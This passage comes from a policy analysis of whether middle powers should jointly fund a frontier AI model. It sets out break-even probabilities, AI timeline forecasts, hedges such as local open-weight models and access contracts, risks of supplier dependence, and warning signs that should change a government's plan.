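The table shows how high p must be for the project to break even.

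| Added chance of preventing the loss (q) | Cost $500bn, loss $20tn | Cost $1.45tn, loss $20tn | Cost $500bn, loss $100tn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | Never worth it | 10% |
| 10% | 25% | 73% | 5% |
| 30% | 8% | 24% | 2% |

Another drawback is hard to put in dollars. Leicht admits that using chip-making equipment to protect the project's chip purchases would use up some of its members' best leverage, which they could otherwise have used to bargain for access to American models.

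The members would not lose all the money if the project failed. Leicht expects $275 billion to $300 billion of it to go on chips and data centres, which could run other people's models. The members would also own the company. If they could recover a quarter of the $500 billion, the threshold at a q of 10 percent would fall from 25 to 19 percent. But they would have to use or sell the chips quickly, because newer ones would soon make them much less valuable.

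Leicht's project would cost its ideal members a little under 0.4 percent of their output each year. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts the cost of the original Manhattan Project at 0.4 percent of American GDP at its peak, and that of the Apollo programme at about 0.8 percent. The price alone therefore does not make Leicht's project absurd, and the real doubts are about p and q.

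### How large p and q might be

A value of 30 percent for q is quite optimistic. The coalition has to hold together, get its chips and reach the frontier, and its model then has to prevent the loss. If each of these four steps has a 74 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of all four is 30 percent. If each has a 56 percent chance, the chance of all four is 10 percent.

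A Financial Times column reprinted as Búsqueda's *Las limitaciones del plan de las potencias medias* says Europe and Japan have little chance of catching up in AI, but it gives examples of successful cooperation between middle powers, such as the fighter aircraft that Britain, Italy and Japan are developing. This is modest evidence against Leicht's view that Britain and Japan would stay out of an AI coalition, though Washington is not threatening to punish the countries building the aircraft.

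Spending half as much would probably buy much less than half the protection. Leicht thinks a model a few months behind is too weak if the United States keeps a decisive technology to itself, and unnecessary if it doesn't. But a second-best model would be useful if a country lost access for a year and then regained it, or if Chinese companies stopped publishing models. Leicht also concedes that such models weaken American bargaining power and let firms train on data they don't want to share. These benefits are much smaller than L, though, so they can't justify a project whose purpose is to prevent a permanent loss.

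A smaller national programme has to meet a much lower standard. South Korea produces about 5 percent of the group's output, so its share of a $20 trillion loss would be a little over $1 trillion. If p is 20 percent, South Korea's $3.5 billion programme would pay for itself by raising the chance of avoiding that loss by about 1.6 percentage points. The programme is very unlikely to do this by reaching the frontier with 10,000 GPUs. It might do it by training people who could later join a larger project or judge foreign models well.

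The value of p depends largely on how quickly an American lead would fade. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) predicts that discoveries made with AI will spread rapidly, including to America's rivals, leaving Washington only a short time to benefit from them. That would make a permanent loss less likely. But the article also advises Washington to use that time to build a durable advantage, and p would rise if Washington followed that advice.

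Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a few months' lead matters little while a new product takes 24 months to leave the factory. He thinks it would matter much more once automated factories could build, test and improve a product quickly, or if the leading country's firms could patent each invention before anyone else found it. So p depends on both how automated manufacturing is and how good the models are.

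*Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Ahmed and Chorev, 2026) argues that AI may widen the gap between middle powers and great powers, but that the leaders will continue to depend on other countries' resources. A wider gap with continued mutual dependence would be unpleasant, but much less severe than the loss that p is meant to describe.

### The years in which building now would help

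The calculation so far treats p and q as separate numbers, but both depend on when transformative AI arrives. A four-year project can't prevent a loss that happens in two years. If transformative AI is decades away, the coalition can wait and decide when it knows more. The benefit is the sum of p × q × L over all possible dates, and q is close to zero for the early dates.

Leicht thinks a project that went well might deploy a frontier model about two years after launch. Governments would need time to agree first. The European Commission took 17 months from announcing its gigafactory plan to opening the tender. If a coalition moved faster than that and launched its project at the end of 2027, it could have a frontier model at the start of 2030. Delaying the whole effort by five years would push that to 2035. Starting now would therefore matter mainly if transformative AI arrives between 2030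 and 2035.

This gives a more useful test than a single value of p. In the earlier chain of questions, each yes after the first has a 75 percent chance given the ones before it, so if AI is advancing fast, the chance that the other three answers are all yes is about 42 percent. If q is 30 percent and the project costs the original $500 billion, it breaks even when the chance of transformative AI arriving in those five years is at least 20 percent. That threshold rises to 59 percent if q is 10 percent at the same cost, and to 57 percent if q stays at 30 percent but the cost is $1.45 trillion.

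Brendan Halstead gives a 20 percent chance that an automated coder arrives between January 2030 and January 2035. Scott Alexander's forecast implies about a one-in-six chance for the same period, if his probability is spread evenly between the dates he gives. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give only about a 20 percent chance for the whole period up to 2039. These forecasts describe different kinds of AI, but none of them reaches 57 percent. So at a loss of $20 trillion, the project breaks even only if it has a good chance of success and meets hardly any retaliation.

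A government that expects transformative AI later might still want to start building early, to be safe. But Leicht expects any one frontier model to be useful for only about three months, so the government would have to keep paying for new ones. If the coalition reached the frontier in 2030 and continued to spend $125 billion a year, staying there until 2040 would cost another $1.25 trillion, much of it spent before transformative AI arrived.

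Some changes would both raise p and lower q. If Washington restricted models more tightly, a middle power would have more reason to want its own, but it would probably also have more trouble buying chips. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for frontier AI research. He also expects a project to learn a lot from engineers it hires away from American companies, but those engineers would have less to teach as the companies divided their secrets among smaller teams. A minister who sees the danger growing should therefore not assume that the case for building is getting stronger.

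### Very large losses and very small chances

If L is $100 trillion and q is 30 percent, the project needs only a 4 percent chance that transformative AI arrives between 2030 and 2035 to be justified. This is troubling, because an advocate can justify any project, however unlikely the danger, by making the imagined loss large enough. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward that he almost certainly can't deliver.

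One reply is that permanent losses deserve extra weight. A country that is 5 percent poorer for ten years can borrow, change its policy and recover, but one that has lost its independence can't try another policy or rely on later gambles to make up the loss. This seems right, and it justifies more caution than a simple average of outcomes would suggest. But a government should say how much extra weight it gives these losses. If it counts each dollar of permanent loss twice, the threshold at a q of 10 percent falls from 25 to 12.5 percent, which is a large change but still allows the answer to be no.

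The loss is also finite, at least in money. If the group lost all its income forever, the loss would total about $1,200 trillion at a 3 percent discount rate. Even then, p would have to exceed 0.4 percent when q is 10 percent. Nobody can price independence in the same way, which may be the strongest reason to set L high.

Raising L makes every way of preventing the loss more valuable, so it doesn't favour building in particular. Suppose an access deal would cost a government $10 billion and prevent the loss in 2 percent of the cases where it would otherwise happen, while a $500 billion frontier model would prevent it in 30 percent. The deal then gives more than three times as much protection per dollar, whatever L is. A government that is very worried about a permanent loss should first buy whatever gives the most protection per dollar, and then ask how much a frontier model would add.

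Building could also cause a permanent loss. The country might lose American military protection, or its project might make a race between the superpowers more dangerous. If p is 20 percent and q is 10 percent, the project lowers the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points. If it also raises the chance of an equally bad disaster by 2 points in some other way, it has no net benefit, however large L is.

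The objection about tiny chances is much stronger at 0.1 percent than at 20 percent, because nobody can tell a 0.1 percent chance of falling permanently behind from a 0.01 percent chance, and the difference would change the answer completely. For chances that small, a government would do better to stick to cheap measures it would want anyway. The chance that AI leaves some middle powers permanently behind doesn't look that small, so the size of q is usually the more important question.

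### What each hedge costs and when it pays

The measures below cost far less than a frontier model, but most of them fail in some scenario.

| Hedge | Public cost | Most useful when | Least useful when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad adoption | Training and reform of public bodies; firms pay for most of the rest | Access continues, especially if progress is slow | Suppliers withdraw and there is no good substitute |
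| Local copies of open-weight models | Almost nothing to store; more to run | The frontier premium is small, or the interruption short | New open models stop appearing and the frontier moves fast |
| Access contracts | Land, power and political effort for data centres; developers may pay for construction | Progress is fast and Washington still allows commercial sales | Washington withholds models on security grounds |
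| Supply-chain leverage | Little where it already exists; years of investment where it doesn't | The premium is large but the leader still needs foreign suppliers | The leader can replace them or retaliate elsewhere |
| A small expert team | About €100 million to start, on the scale of AISI | The government must judge models, suppliers and forecasts | Ministers ignore its advice |
| Computing capacity | About $3 billion for South Korea's 10,000 GPUs | Open models are good, or the country later decides to build | The country can't replace ageing chips |

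A mix works best if its parts fail in different circumstances. Local copies combine well with leverage, which is most useful when the premium is large and local copies lose much of their value. Access contracts and American chips are a weaker combination because a hostile decision in Washington could affect both, though chips already in the country would keep running. Brookings suggests that middle powers buy advanced chips together and hold some in reserve. Chips become outdated in storage, so it would make more sense to use the reserve for ordinary work and have a plan for reassigning it.

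The same applies to a data centre that a country hosts in return for access. If the contract lets an American developer control every machine, the host can't use the machines once the developer withdraws its models. The host could ask for the right to run open-weight models on part of the site during an interruption. The developer might well agree, since it would lose little as long as service continued.

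Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) distinguishes hedging, or combining several suppliers with some national capacity, from aligning fully with one superpower. It calls alignment a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to provide access. Its best example of alignment is the United Arab Emirates, which it says used its money, energy and location to win substantial concessions from the United States. But Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the UAE had trouble getting permission to import the chips at all and wasn't in a position to ask for much more. If he is right, even a rich country with plenty of energy has less bargaining power than Chatham House suggests, though the United States might trust Britain or Japan more.

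Chatham House warns that hedging takes a lot of expertise, because American, European and Chinese systems have to be made to work together, and that buying from all three powers may make each of them suspicious. It recommends hedging for technically strong countries that face no immediate threat to their existence, such as Singapore and Japan. Japan is a doubtful example, because it relies on American protection against nuclear-armed neighbours. It could probably use a Chinese open-weight model in a hospital without much trouble, but not in a missile-defence system.

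Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* proposes that middle powers threaten to switch to open-weight models if the United States restricts access. The threat is easy to make and could work against a supplier that wants to raise its prices. It is weakest in Chokepoint World, because nobody would believe that a country would willingly switch to a much worse model. Regular tests would make the threat more credible. For example, a tax office could run on an open model for one week a year, which would also show the government how large the frontier premium is for that kind of work.

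The expert team and the computing capacity would also make a later attempt to build AI less hopeless. Epoch AI counted eight South Korean models as notable in 2025, according to South Korea's science ministry, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. None of the Korean models matched the best American or Chinese systems, but Korea now has people who have trained large models. A country can also prepare sites and power connections in advance. Leicht considers 18 to 24 months a realistic time to build a big data centre, and part of that goes on permits and electricity. Even slow governments can sometimes move quickly, as Germany did when it built liquefied natural gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis.

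If transformative AI has a 4 percent chance of arriving in any given year around 2030, a project that was ready a year sooner would gain about $100 billion in expected benefit, using the earlier figures and a q of 30 percent. If the coalition has only a one-in-four chance of ever going ahead, preparation that saves that year is worth about $25 billion today. Much of that preparation, such as extra power connections, would also help a country that only ever adopted AI.

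### Adoption that deepens dependence

Some ways of adopting AI make a later cut-off much worse, most obviously building an essential service around one company's model and letting the old way of working disappear. Ukraine's armed forces came to rely on Starlink, an American satellite internet system, and then had their access restricted. According to Búsqueda, the Canadian prime minister responded by promising to step up work on Canada's own satellites. An army can't easily go back to the radios it used before, and a hospital that has dismissed its medical secretaries would have a similar problem if it lost access to the AI that replaced them.

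Dependence usually builds up through small decisions. Chatham House lists proprietary software interfaces, proprietary data formats and staff training specific to one supplier, none of which looks like a strategic choice when an official signs the contract. Brookings expects the problem to get worse as foreign platforms move from offices into factories and infrastructure, where replacing them means stopping machines. Buying a chatbot to draft letters is therefore fairly harmless, but a system that controls the power grid deserves much more scrutiny, even if it costs less.

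In public contracts, the government could require suppliers to store its data in a form that other suppliers' systems can read, and to show that a second model can take over. Chatham House recommends setting money aside and agreeing terms with alternative suppliers in advance. For factories, Brookings suggests training shared models without moving the raw data out of the plant. The firms would then keep control of the data that gives them bargaining power.

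These conditions make adoption slower and more expensive, so it would be a mistake to impose them everywhere. A small shop, for example, can change its AI supplier in an afternoon. The conditions make most sense where a failure would be dangerous or where switching suppliers would take longer than an interruption is likely to last.

Adopting too little can also lead to dependence. Leicht worries that countries that fail to secure computing power in time will face sudden demand for AI and accept Chinese-built infrastructure to meet it, which would bring political and economic ties. A government in a hurry has little time to negotiate for the ability to move its data or for a second supplier. One that adopts early has a better chance of getting reasonable terms.

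### Signs that should change the plan

AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), also by Leicht, identifies three things to watch: how useful AI is to armed forces, how far the best models stay ahead of widely available ones, and how scarce chips remain. A superpower can keep its models to itself and still benefit if AI's main value is military, but if the value is mainly economic, it has to let firms use them, and probably allies too. The table includes these three and others drawn from the evidence on pace and access.

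| Sign | What it should change |
|---|---|
| Open models fall a year or more behind, from four to seven months now | Rely less on local copies and put more effort into access and leverage |
| Chinese developers stop publishing their best models | Help a group of countries keep a good open model available |
| AI proves decisive in a war or a major cyber attack | Expect tighter American controls, and meet American security standards early |
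| Washington cuts off foreigners while Americans keep access | Treat commercial contracts as weaker protection, and bargain jointly with other middle powers |
| Washington blocks chips for data centres in allied countries | Stop counting on trading computing power for access, and lower q as well |
| Good chips become plentiful from several suppliers | Worry less about a cut-off, and expect building to become cheaper |
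| AI research speeds up well beyond METR's estimate of twice the earlier pace | Give up a project that can't finish in time, and seek guarantees while leverage lasts |
| Progress stalls for a year or more | Put money into adoption, and postpone any decision to build |
| A coalition of middle powers holds together under American pressure | Raise q, and reconsider a joint model |

Some of these signs are ambiguous. AI Frontiers points out that dangerous misuse could force even China to publish less, so fewer open models might mean that AI had become more dangerous, not that China had become less willing to share. The government should respond to the reduced supply of open models in either case, but if AI has become more dangerous, it should also spend more on defence against misuse.

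Evidence that AI is speeding up can also either strengthen or weaken the case for building. Building becomes more attractive if the evidence moves the expected date of transformative AI from 2050 to 2033, but less attractive if it moves the date from 2033 to 2028, because the project would then finish too late. A government that planned to build once AI became a serious prospect would make the wrong choice in the second case.

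Most of these signs will be noisy. A single METR result or one delayed model release isn't a good reason to move billions of dollars, so it would be sensible to wait until at least two independent measures agree. But Leicht told 80,000 Hours that political awareness will already lag at least a few months behind what is needed, and waiting would add to that delay.

A government can shorten that delay by deciding in advance what it will do. For example, it could ask its expert team to report on the open-model lag every three months, and authorise the finance ministry to release money for chips if the lag passes a year. Allies could agree on the first steps of a joint project, such as reserving sites and power, before committing to the rest. They would lose some money if the danger never came, but they could stop before committing the $500 billion.
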